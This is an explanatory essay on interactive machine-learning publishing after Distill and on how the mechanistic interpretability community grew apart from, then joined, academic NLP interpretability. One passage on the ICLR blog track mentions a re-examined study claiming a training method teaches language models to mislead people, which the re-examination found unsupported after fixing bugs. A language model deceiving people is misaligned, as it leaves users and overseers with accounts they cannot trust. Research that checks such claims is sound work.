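A new journal, *The Alignment Journal*, tries to solve the motivation problem by paying reviewers, with a bonus for early reports. It also publishes a review summary with each paper. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on 22 October 2026 that it was open for submissions. In their earlier plans, the organizers expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review, publish reviewers' names by default once a paper was accepted, and have a reviewer write the summary.

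The summary serves as a second abstract that covers the paper's weaknesses, how it relates to earlier work and who should read it. Under the original plan, authors don't have to agree with it, but they can withdraw the paper if they and the reviewers can't settle on acceptable wording. Readers get less detail than they did from Distill's complete public reviews, but they may find a page written for them more useful than a long exchange between reviewers and authors.

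The journal also has more support than Distill's volunteers had. *Organization, Personnel, and Scope*, announced shortly before the journal opened, lists eight senior editors, two managing editors, a software lead and a head of operations. A philanthropic fund is covering the first year. The editors judge finished manuscripts and don't promise to help design them, so they should avoid the hours of unpaid coaching that wore out Distill's editors.

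It is too early to tell whether paying reviewers works. On the day the Alignment Journal opened, its home page listed four papers under review and no published ones. Researchers can nominate themselves to review a paper, and three of the nine reviewer places for the four papers were filled.

None of the four was mainly about interpretability, and the journal's scope excludes much of what Distill published. A paper's main claim has to be significant apart from the particular model it studied. The editors reject without review any interpretability paper that reports findings about a model but makes no formal claim about what such findings can establish. Distill's *Curve Detectors* article would probably fail this test. A paper like *Toy Models* would have a better chance, because its explanation of when superposition is beneficial doesn't depend on any one trained model. The editors also want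 refutations of published results, which could include an argument that a popular interpretability method can't support the conclusions people draw from it.

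## What happened to interactive publishing after Distill?

When Distill stopped, its editors pointed anyone who wanted to continue in its style to its open-source template. People kept using the template, mostly for single articles on their own sites. The venues that came closest to replacing the journal asked authors for simpler pages. Meanwhile, interpretability researchers had moved from image classifiers to language models, and much of their interactive work went into tools for browsing thousands of features.

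### The template without the journal

Distill's template handles footnotes, equations, wide figures and citations that open when the reader hovers over them, which scientists would rather not program themselves. Other templates have since incorporated it. *A more open process*, the instructions for ICLR's blog track, gives authors a sample post to start from, with the line "layout: distill" in its header. *Creating a Blog Post in Markdown*, written for another blog track, starts from ICLR's version. Frere's *Bringing paper to life* offers a newer template for the same purpose. Authors write in Markdown, a simple way of formatting plain text, and add components for interactive figures.

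Most researchers don't make a web page for their papers, and those who do rarely make an interactive one. For *PAPER2WEB*, Chen, Lv and colleagues (2025) collected AI papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found project homepages for 10,716 papers and none for 85,843, so about one in nine had one. They then checked 2,000 homepages by hand. Many contained only text and still images, a fair number had videos or animations, and comparatively few were interactive.

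### VISxAI

VISxAI, a workshop on explaining AI through visualization, began while Distill was still publishing. It meets at IEEE VIS, a large visualization conference. In the first call for submissions, *VISxAI workshop CfP*, Strobelt (2018) asked for blog posts, notebooks and position papers. The organizers call the articles they want "explainables" or "explorables".

Distill and the VISxAI workshop shared people and sometimes articles. Görtler, Kehlbeck and Deussen presented a visual introduction to Gaussian processes at the first workshop, and Distill published it the next year. At VISxAI 2022, a speaker who had worked on Distill proposed reusable design patterns, because making such visualizations seemed to require "learning an entirely new discipline". Distill's editors had also complained that few people had the necessary skills.

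The workshop is small but has lasted. IEEE VIS's *VISxAI* (2024) lists 14 presentations for the seventh edition, and its *VISxAI* (2025) dates the eighth to 2 November 2025. Fred Hohman, who had published in Distill and edited The Parametric Press, helped chair both.

### The ICLR blog track

ICLR began accepting blog posts in 2022. In *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions*, Bubeck, Dobre and colleagues argued that few researchers kept a blog because posts earned little recognition, and that those who did were often well established or worked for companies that could pay designers. They argued that a peer-reviewed track would let a student publish one good post without first building an audience.

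The founders wanted to avoid Distill's standard of "100+ hours" per article. They restricted authors to Markdown, which allows images, videos and equations but makes elaborate interactive figures difficult. They also thought Distill had stayed marginal because it wasn't connected to a large conference.

At first, every post had to discuss a paper that had already appeared at ICLR, and nobody could write about their own work or their institution's. The rules have since loosened. ICLR's *Call For Blogposts* for 2026 also invites new interpretations of known methods, discussions of reproducibility, and ideas that didn't work. Authors now have to declare conflicts of interest, and reviewers judge whether those posts are critical enough. Posts can be in HTML as well as Markdown, but according to the instructions, authors use HTML at their own risk, and the call repeats the line about avoiding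 100-hour articles.

The figures come from ICLR (2024), ICLR's *Announcing Accepted Blogposts* and the fact sheet that ICLR (2026) released.

| Conference | Submitted posts | Accepted posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | over 60 | 20 |
| 2024 | not given | 22 |
| 2025 | 96 | 48 |
| 2026 | not given | 58 shown as posters |

The track now publishes more in a year than Distill did in total, though its posts are usually much less elaborate. The track is still a tiny part of the conference, which accepted 5,357 ordinary papers in 2026, about 92 for every blog poster.

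Some posts serve the same purpose as Distill's discussion article. In ICLR's *BlogTrack 2026* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined a paper from the previous year's conference that had argued that a common training method can teach language models to mislead people. They found major bugs in its code, and after correcting them for one experiment, they no longer found support for the original claim. Unlike Distill's critics, they didn't need an editor's invitation, but the page doesn't include a reply from the original authors.

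### How TMLR reviews a web page

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a sister journal of JMLR, has come closest to giving interactive articles the status Distill wanted. When it opened in March 2022, Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle wrote in *TMLR is now accepting submissions* (2022) that they were considering interactive formats and would set up a committee. Cho, Kamath and colleagues reported in *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (2024) that they were still testing an internal version. TMLR announced Beyond PDF, a web format with interactive figures and videos, on 25 November 2025.

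The journal reviews papers double-blind, so authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. According to the FAQ on JMLR's website, only the editor handling a paper and the editors-in-chief can see who wrote it before acceptance. With a PDF, authors mainly have to delete their names. A web page can also identify them through its address, the edit history of its code, or a figure loaded from their own server. Authors therefore have to remove identifying details from all the files, and reviewers need a copy hosted somewhere other than the authors' website.

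ICLR's blog track shows how awkward it can be to review web posts anonymously. In 2022 authors worked in a private copy of the track's repository, removed their names and uploaded a ZIP file, but many posts needed repairs once the organizers put them online. Authors now submit their files to the track's public repository as a proposed change. Software checks that they have changed only the permitted files, builds the page and posts a link to it. Reviewers read the page and submit their reviews on OpenReview, a website for peer review. The organizers ask reviewers not to look at the edit history, which may reveal the authors. Anonymity therefore depends on good faith, as it does in double-blind review of any paper already online as a preprint. Authors who want more protection can open an anonymous GitHub account.

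TMLR also avoids one of Distill's drawbacks, because its authors don't have to give up conferences. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* bar work that has appeared in another peer-reviewed venue, as Distill's rules did. But ICLR selected 75 TMLR papers for presentation in 2025, and that October the journal joined a scheme that also covers NeurIPS and ICML. A young researcher could therefore publish an interactive article in TMLR and still have a conference presentation to show an employer.

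It is unclear how many papers have used the Beyond PDF format. TMLR gives no count on its home page or in its news. The journal published more than 908 papers in total in 2024, the year before it announced the format.

### From images to text

Feature visualization, Distill's most recognizable kind of picture, didn't carry over well to language models. Gradient ascent works on an image because pixels can change by small amounts, but words can't, so the same procedure tends to produce gibberish. Researchers mostly show real passages instead, with each word coloured by how active the feature is there. The loss was limited, since the experiments in Tübingen had already found that people learned more from real photographs than from synthetic images.

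A feature dashboard collects such passages on one page. The dashboards Bricken and colleagues published with *Towards Monosemanticity* show passages from several levels of activation, a chart of how often each level occurs, and the words the feature makes the model more or less likely to predict.

The weaker passages matter because the strongest ones can mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found that a single neuron's top sentences could suggest one clear concept in one dataset and a different one in another.

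The first Transformer Circuits articles had interactive attention displays that let readers hover over a word and see which earlier words each attention head drew on. A layer has several heads, each with its own attention weights. These displays show where a head gets its information but not what the head does with it. In a 2026 post for the ICLR track, Cao, Zhang and colleagues write that attention maps and probes "reveal only partial structure".

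A plot of a model's internal states can seem to support one explanation when a simpler one would produce the same picture. Park and colleagues gave language models random walks through a network of words. When they flattened the models' representations of those words into two dimensions, the words formed the shape of the network. This looked like evidence that the models had reorganized their concepts to fit the task. Andy Arditi argues in another 2026 post that the picture could have a simpler cause. Arditi started with random representations, mixed each word's representation once with those of its neighbours, and got the same shape. Disabling the attention heads that continue repeated patterns also made the models much worse at the task, which suggests that the models relied on those heads. Adebayo and colleagues had exposed much the same problem with saliency maps in 2018.

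### What a reader can check in an attribution graph

The most ambitious of the newer interfaces is the attribution graph, which Anthropic's team introduced on its own website in March 2025. It traces how a language model arrived at a particular word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs throughout. One of them traces how the model answers "Austin" when it completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

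To make the graph, the team replaces part of the model with a substitute built from sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. Each node is a word of the prompt, an active feature, a possible next word, or an error, meaning something the substitute fails to reproduce. The lines between nodes show how much one contributes to another. With the attention weights held fixed, these contributions simply add up:

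input to t = Σ a_s × w_st + b_t

Here a_s is the activity of an earlier node s, w_st is the strength of its connection to feature t, and b_t is a constant. As an invented example, suppose b_t is zero and a "Texas" feature receives 3 from the word "Dallas", 1 from features for "state" and 0.5 from errors, which the method can't explain. The total is 4.5, and errors account for one ninth of it.

A reader who doubts the label "Texas" can click on the node and read the passages that activate it. They can also follow the lines from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and see that a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" contributes too. The article also reports that when the team replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step is real, because a label that merely sounded right would not have predicted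 the new answer.

Readers can't check everything. The team removes weak connections to keep the graph legible, and groups and names the features by hand. The graph doesn't show why the model attended to certain words, because the method takes the attention weights as given. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published graphs are among its successes. Since Anthropic doesn't release the weights of the model in the article, outsiders can't repeat the California test on it.

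Neuronpedia, a public website founded by Johnny Lin, hosts feature dashboards for open models. Visitors can search for a feature by its description or try it on their own text. Since May 2025, they have also been able to create attribution graphs for a few small models and alter features to see how the output changes. OpenAI released Microscope, a simpler browser for the neurons of image models, in 2020.

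### Explanations for readers or tools for researchers?

By Bret Victor's standard, an explanation needs an author to guide the reader, so a dashboard is a tool, not an explanation. A researcher can use one to find out in a minute whether a feature responds to legal terms, but a newcomer who opens the same page sees a chart and many highlighted sentences, with no suggestion of what to ask.

The text of the attribution-graph articles leads the reader through an argument, and the graphs let a sceptic test individual steps. This is close to what Victor wanted, but it suits a fairly small audience because a reader has to know what a feature is, what an error node is and which parts of the model the graph leaves out. Distill's best figures required less background knowledge, since anyone could see that one image looked like a floppy ear and another like a snout.

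Specialists gained more from the change. A Distill article showed the neurons its authors had chosen. A public browser also includes the dull and confusing features an author would leave out, which critics need when they look for counterexamples.

### Was effort the bottleneck?

Distill's editors concluded that effort and a shortage of skills, rather than a lack of credit, kept people from writing interactive articles. The founders of ICLR's blog track instead blamed the lack of recognition, but their track both required less work and offered the name of a major conference. The rise from about 60 submissions to 96 shows that plenty of people will write explanations on those terms, but not which change persuaded them.

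TMLR's Beyond PDF is a clearer test because it gives authors credit but leaves the work of designing a figure much the same. If authors keep sending the journal hundreds of PDFs and only a handful of web pages, Distill's editors were probably right that the work is the main obstacle.

Homepages are some evidence for the editors' view. A homepage earns no formal credit, yet thousands of researchers have made one, often from a template. Most stopped before the part that takes programming and design, though they may also have decided that a video was enough. Anthropic's interfaces fit the same explanation, since the company could pay people with this rare combination of skills. Adam Pearce, for example, presented an interactive article on language models at VISxAI in 2021 and later co-authored the attribution-graph papers.

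The editors seem right about interactive figures but too pessimistic about plain explanations. Many researchers were willing to write plain explanations once a respected venue stopped expecting 100 hours of work.

### Interactive pages made by AI

If effort was the obstacle, automating the work should remove it. Chen and colleagues built PWAgent, which turns a paper into a homepage for about $0.025. It converts the PDF to text, sorts the contents into passages, figures and links, and drafts a page. A model that can process images then inspects the page piece by piece and corrects the layout.

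Human raters gave these pages 3.16 out of 5 for interactivity, compared with 3.37 for the authors' own homepages and 1.61 for the automatic pages on alphaXiv. That is impressive for two and a half cents, but the comparison is with ordinary project homepages, not with anything like a Distill article.

The test of whether the pages convey a paper's content is much weaker. A language model wrote 50 questions about each paper, and other models tried to answer them from a screenshot of the page. PWAgent's pages scored 4.04, a plain web conversion of the paper scored 4.00, and the authors' own homepages scored 3.00. Chen and colleagues suspect that the homepages lost points because they rely on videos and animations, which a screenshot can't show. A screenshot also can't show what happens when a reader moves a slider, so the quiz mostly measures how much text is on the page. A penalty for wordiness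 reduced the advantage of pages with more text, but the quiz still didn't test human understanding.

In *PaperVoyager*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a more ambitious system. It first lists the mechanisms in a paper that a reader might want to manipulate, then plans the controls and expected display of a module for each, and only then writes the code. They tested it on 19 topics, such as sorting algorithms, gradient descent and planetary orbits, for which experts had built reference websites.

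The score has two parts:

score = 0.6 × share of required modules present + 0.4 × share of controls that work

For the first part, a model reads the comments in the generated code and matches them to a checklist. For the second, a program clicks buttons and moves sliders at random, and a model compares screenshots to judge whether something sensible changed. A page with five of six required modules and 90% of its controls working would get 86 out of 100. It could get that score even if its planets followed the wrong orbits, as long as their motion looked plausible.

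The results are also hard to interpret. PaperVoyager scores 84.4 and the best competing model 57.5 in the paper's table, but the text gives 80.7 and 80.2, so the lead is either 26.9 points or 0.5. The description of the errors is more useful. In 43.3% of the failures, the page departed from its specification. One competing model, asked to compare two training methods called Momentum and Adam, replaced Adam with a simpler method, and a student would have no way of noticing. Other pages had empty spaces marked "coming soon".

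Language models may also be poor judges of what people find clear. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, had six language models rate the readability of NeurIPS abstracts from 1987 to 2024. The models rated readability as about constant until 2022 and higher afterwards, while all 15 standard readability formulas showed the abstracts getting harder to read. The formulas are crude, since they rely on features like word and sentence length, but the disagreement is a good reason to test generated explanations on human readers.

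AI models have improved since these experiments, and building a working page will probably soon be the easy part. Choosing what to show is harder to automate from a PDF. All 19 of PaperVoyager's topics are textbook material that appears many times in models' training data. A figure like those in Distill's interpretability articles requires the network itself, because the author has to compute thousands of activations and then work out which ones matter. Drawing a diagram can also reveal gaps in the author's understanding, as it did for Gabriel Goh, and an author who leaves the drawing to an agent may miss them.

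## Who entered the field through these channels, and who stayed outside?

Anyone could read Distill or join EleutherAI's Discord server, but many academics who already studied the internals of language models didn't know how much research was happening in such places. For several years, they and the people on forums and chat servers worked on similar problems with little contact.

The fullest account of this split is *Mechanistic?*, the history by Saphra and Wiegreffe. It partly reflects one side's view, since both had worked in NLP interpretability, the older academic research on language models, and they published the paper in November 2024 through BlackboxNLP, that community's workshop. But they also got feedback from Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, two of the best-known people on the other side.

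### Where the term came from

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in Distill's Circuits thread. Shortly before he left Google Brain, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit", an opinion based on saliency maps. Olah wanted a name that would persuade such skeptics to reconsider his work. He gave this account from memory in posts in 2024, several years after the events.

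The contrast with saliency maps made sense in computer vision but much less in language research, which the Circuits researchers entered at the end of 2021. Language researchers relied mainly on probes and attention maps, and some already studied single neurons. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the mechanistic approach was new in vision but directly continued existing work on language. The Circuits researchers started without engaging the people already doing that work.

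Machine learning researchers had long paid little attention to language research. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at ICML 2020 referred to the main computer vision conference as to any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

The first explicit definition of "mechanistic interpretability" appeared in Anthropic's first Transformer Circuits article in 2021, which compared the work to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code. People have since used the term much more loosely, and Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings.

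| Meaning | What counts as mechanistic | An example that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | The account of induction heads |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's weights or activations | A probe that reads grammatical number from activations |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community | A forum post by one of its members, whatever the method |
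| Broad cultural | Any research on interpreting AI, especially language models | A saliency map |

A causal mechanism is a function that turns some variables of a system into others. For example, a language model given the text "ABABA" should predict "B". Some attention heads locate an earlier "A", and others attend to what came after it. This partly explains how the model gets from input to output, and researchers can test the explanation by intervening on the heads. Finding information in the activations with a probe isn't enough to identify a causal mechanism, because the model may not use that information.

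Some researchers want an even stricter definition that requires explaining the complete path from input to output. The account of induction heads would not meet this definition, since it doesn't explain how the model recognizes that "ABABA" is a repeating pattern. But some academic work met the ordinary narrow definition before the term existed, such as the 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues changed a language model's internal states.

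To use the cultural meanings, Saphra and Wiegreffe had to decide who belonged to which community. They classify a paper as mechanistic if its lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic interpretability community or the related AI alignment community, and as NLP interpretability if its lead authors have close ties to the ACL community. The rule requires knowledge of people's careers and works badly for anyone with ties to both groups, but it matches how people talked at the time. In his popular 2022 guide, Nanda avoided a strict definition and wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher, wrote in 2024 that the difference seemed to lie mainly in the authors' social network.

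### How the venues kept people apart

Until mid-2023, mechanistic interpretability researchers shared most of their work on blogs, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. They rarely posted it as preprints or submitted it to conferences. Some people in the alignment community argued against publication because they feared a better understanding of models would help others build dangerous ones.

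An academic who kept up with preprints and conference proceedings could therefore miss almost all of this work. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, mechanistic researchers may have assumed that academics stayed off the forums because they weren't interested, while many academics didn't know about the discussions there.

Popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability often had reading lists on language models that began with papers from 2021 or 2022, leaving out most of the earlier work on probes and attention. Someone who entered the field through these tutorials could become a capable researcher without hearing of the BlackboxNLP workshop.

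The same venues let in people whom university departments would probably have turned away. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, members of the mechanistic interpretability community came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. Many joined because they believed language models threatened human survival and that understanding the models could reduce the danger.

### Two careers without a doctorate

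Olah entered the field more through personal contacts than through open venues. He left university to support an acquaintance whom the police had wrongly accused of making bombs, and never went back. While designing 3D printers on his Thiel Fellowship, he joined a seminar run by Michael Nielsen, who treated him much like a graduate student for six months to a year. Nielsen was writing a textbook on neural networks at the time and later sat on Distill's steering committee.

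Olah then wrote to research groups asking to visit. He spent about a week on one email to the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who accepted him as a doctoral student, but Olah didn't take the place. After he gave a talk at Google, Jeff Dean offered him an internship, which lasted two years. Google Brain had about 30 people at the time. All this happened before Distill existed, though the blog Olah wrote partly during those years was a kind of open publication. He tells almost everyone who asks his advice to go to university.

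Nanda came later, when a small field already existed. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him, he was 26, had only an undergraduate degree, and led the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He had started in mathematics and worked at Anthropic before joining DeepMind, where he expected to be an ordinary researcher. The team's leader stepped down a few months later, and Nanda took over.

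Nanda called his success "mostly luck". He said a newcomer to a tiny, fast-growing field can quickly become one of its most experienced people, for reasons that have little to do with ability. By then he had mentored about 50 people in four years, and his interviewer thought seven of them were doing important work at leading AI companies.

Both men are well known because they succeeded. Their careers show that the field would accept someone without a doctorate, but not how often it did.

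### MATS

When people ask Nanda to mentor them, he usually tells them to apply to MATS. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the programme as a key point of entry since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. Participants, called scholars or fellows, work on a research project with an experienced mentor for about three months.

The programme has grown quickly. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports 63 scholars and 20 mentors in the fifth round. About 48% of the scholars were still studying for a bachelor's, master's or doctoral degree. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 fellows over four years, more than 100 mentors and more than 150 papers, and says that about 80% of alumni work directly on AI safety or security. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* says the programme has since moved from two rounds a year to three.

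These totals cover every subject that MATS teaches, including security and governance, so they don't show how many people entered interpretability. They are still large for such a small field. In April 2024, Anthropic's team estimated that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time jobs, and a single round of MATS had just trained more people than that across all subjects.

MATS gives its fellows more than an open chat server can. For summer 2026 it offered a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of computing, housing, meals and a research manager. In *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of survey answers, 32 alumni said they had gained better research skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. According to the analysis, more engaged alumni were more likely to answer. Even so, alumni mentioned contacts and credentials nearly as often as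 skills, although people in the field often say that only good work counts.

A few alumni went on to work on making models more capable. The organizers' *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three people from earlier rounds who chose that description of their work, two of whom were helping to train new models at Anthropic.

### The dispute over rediscovered methods

In 2023, mechanistic researchers began publishing at academic conferences, where more language researchers read their papers. Several complained publicly that the newcomers were rediscovering old methods. Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, praised one new paper on reading and controlling models' internal representations but objected that it ignored a large body of work from the previous five years.

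The clearest case is activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two 2020 papers, one by Vig and colleagues and one by Geiger and colleagues. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used it in a paper known as ROME, which located and edited facts inside a language model. Nanda credited ROME with the method in his guide, where he classed activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but not ROME itself.

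Only the cultural meaning can explain this, because ROME fits the technical meanings by intervening directly on a model's activations, but it came from researchers outside the community.

The earlier authors were annoyed to lose credit, but missing their warnings could do more damage to the research. Academics had known since 2018 that a probe can seem to find grammar in a network with random weights. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that newer methods, including sparse autoencoders, have many of the same weaknesses earlier researchers found in probes, such as a lack of causal evidence. A newcomer whose reading list starts in 2021 may have to rediscover these problems.

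Mechanistic interpretability researchers gave different answers, and some admitted the oversight. On LessWrong in 2023, a reader said that causal scrubbing, a way to test a proposed circuit, seemed close to work by Geiger and colleagues. One of its developers replied that the team knew that work and considered its own method importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it. Another commenter defended the duplication, writing that groups often study one idea under different names and that a second group may notice something the first missed.

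That defence is reasonable in some cases. The study of induction heads, for example, went beyond earlier descriptions of single attention heads by explaining how pairs of heads work together, and it impressed academic researchers too. The defence is weaker for a paper that repeats an old method without comparing the results, because readers can't tell whether the second group has noticed anything new.

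Nanda responded by publishing where academics would look. He and his colleagues had studied how a small network learns arithmetic. They rewrote the study for academic readers, and ICLR accepted it in 2023. He said this took a lot of effort, made in the hope of interesting academics in the subject. At a BlackboxNLP panel later that year, he conceded that mechanistic interpretability researchers had mostly approached general machine learning conferences and neglected specialized language venues. The ACL's preprint rules, which it has since relaxed, had put some of them off.

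### How the two communities came together

BlackboxNLP devoted that 2023 panel to mechanistic interpretability and invited mechanistic researchers to take part. The first ICML workshop on the subject, in 2024, had organizers from both sides, including Nanda and the language researcher Mor Geva. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) then published a long paper, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their co-authors included Nanda and others from AI companies, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a researcher at MATS, and academics such as Geva and David Bau.

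Saphra co-wrote the November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, and Geva and Biderman were among its senior advisors. Its history of the field starts well before Distill and includes Jeffrey Elman's 1991 work tracking the internal states of a small network as it read a sentence word by word. The survey also covers the probing studies of 2016 to 2019, so a student who starts with it will learn about the work that the older tutorials left out.

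The two groups also came to share the name. By 2026, according to the LessWrong post *What did scheming mech interp mean pre 2023*, people used "mech interp" for any technique that looks inside a model, and called the original project of reverse engineering "ambitious" mech interp. The broader meaning includes probes, the standard tool of the academics whom the term had once left out. When one reader doubted that anyone would call a simple probe mechanistic, another pointed to the posters at that year's ICML workshop.

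Money may explain part of this. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that students need advisors and funders need people to fund, so academics had good reasons to adopt a fashionable label. In 2024, Nanda was pleased to notice that people with no connection to effective altruism, the charitable movement behind much of the funding, had begun to use the label. Sharing a label makes the communities look closer than they are. In slides for a talk on their paper, Saphra and Wiegreffe note that mechanistic researchers still rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite invitations. The groups' interests also differed somewhat. Academics made more use of linguistics and the theory of computation, while mechanistic researchers concentrated on circuits and on how abilities develop during training.

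Recruiting has widened since then. MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme on a mailing list for computational linguists, a group the forums had not reached.

### What publication counts can show

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) provides the most careful count of the academic side. It covers every paper from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading natural language processing conferences, plus the papers they cited and the papers that cited them, for a total of 185,384. Papers in the category "interpretability and analysis" rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, a 78% increase and the fastest growth among the categories that had existed throughout.

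To compare how often people cited these papers, the team used the citation success index:

CSI = P(a random interpretability paper has more citations than a random paper from another category in the same year)

If two interpretability papers have 3 and 10 citations and two translation papers have 1 and 5, the interpretability paper has more citations in three of the four possible pairings, so the index is 75%. It would still be 75% if the 10 were 1,000, so one famous paper can't distort the result. For 2023, the index against machine translation was 57.1%. Most citations to interpretability papers also came from outside the category, although the team had to use software to sort many of the citing papers by topic.

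Academic interpretability was therefore growing and widely read while forum researchers were overlooking it. But the study doesn't measure the gap between the two communities, because Mosbach and colleagues left out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Anthropic's articles, as well as BlackboxNLP and the general machine learning conferences. They partly made up for this by surveying 138 people, some of whom named blog posts that had influenced them. So some self-published work had reached academics by 2024, but how much is unknown.

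Counts that rely on the word "mechanistic" have the opposite weakness of missing relevant work. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and found 3 papers for "mechanistic interpretability" in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024, compared with 1,963 for "explainable artificial intelligence" in 2024. They warn that such searches miss blogs, forums and papers that describe similar work without using the term. The count of 9 for 2023 is clearly far too low, since sparse autoencoder research alone had appeared in several forum posts by then.

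*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, a 3.7-fold increase. Some of that increase may come from academics who renamed what they were already doing.

None of these studies counts people, and a study of who works with whom could easily miss newcomers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) studied the divide between those two fields using co-authorship, which it considers a clearer sign of collaboration than citations. To keep the network dense enough to analyse, it excluded everyone with only one paper, leaving 4,564 people, or 22% of the total. A similar study of interpretability would exclude most people who wrote one paper during a summer programme and everyone who only wrote forum posts.

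### Open venues, money and language models

Language models became famous, AI companies hired interpretability teams, and donors paid for training and research, all at about the same time. These changes would have drawn people into the field even without open chat servers.

The rise of language models probably explains much of the field's growth. Interpretability papers increased by 78% at ACL and EMNLP, where the mechanistic community was hardly present, so its forums can't have contributed much there. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* also attributes the recent growth to demand created by the models. Saphra and Wiegreffe's claim that the mechanistic community is responsible for much of the growth in interpretability research is hard to check without a count that covers both conference papers and forum posts.

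Funding seems to matter most for who stays. Charities linked to effective altruism have granted millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. Distill's #circuits channel was open to everyone, yet the Circuits thread gained only two outside authors. Activity on EleutherAI's equally open server nearly stopped in 2022, and its revival depended partly on funding. People could watch and sometimes help in an open channel, but few could do months of research without pay.

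Companies provided the jobs and changed what counted as a qualification. Nanda calls a paper a "portable credential", because good work counts wherever someone did it. That helps people without degrees, but only if employers are willing to read the paper. A university that requires a doctorate can't accept a forum post instead, however good it is.

The journals and chat communities probably affected who entered the field more than how many people did. They showed research to readers who already worried about AI risk, gave them problems they could start on alone, and let beginners' work reach employers. Academic conferences would have attracted more linguistics students and fewer self-taught programmers. This is a guess based on the timing and on what participants say about themselves, since nobody has tested it by comparing similar people who did and didn't use the journals and chat communities.

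### Who was still left out

Joining an open server is free, but using it well takes a lot of spare time. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people who write to him without a prestigious degree can still impress him if they have contributed to a useful code library or helped with a paper. People usually have to do such work before they get any stipend, which is much easier for students and people with savings than for someone with young children or two jobs.

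MATS pays its fellows, which removes part of the problem, but mostly for those who can move. The autumn 2026 round ran for ten weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London. Visas can be an obstacle too. Olah, who is Canadian, found that almost all American work visas require an undergraduate degree. He got a visa for people of extraordinary ability, which a beginner is very unlikely to qualify for.

Contacts also mattered more than the openness of the forums suggests. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention invitation-only workshops and student groups at elite universities where members discuss AI risk over free meals. Nanda advises applicants to meet people from the labs at conferences or write to them directly. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes an ethnographic study of the wider AI safety community, in which Ahmed and colleagues found close-knit networks, shared jargon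 and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and saw a risk that everyone would come to think alike. Newcomers to such a community may not be able to tell from its public posts whose opinion counts.

Language is the least documented barrier. The main forums, servers and tutorials are in English. Written discussion is easier to follow in a second language than a phone call, and automatic translation helps further, but participants also have to write well enough for strangers to take them seriously. MATS's published figures cover only people who were admitted, and don't include their first languages or home countries. A breakdown of rejected applicants would be more informative, but it would still miss people who never heard of the programme or assumed it wasn't for them.
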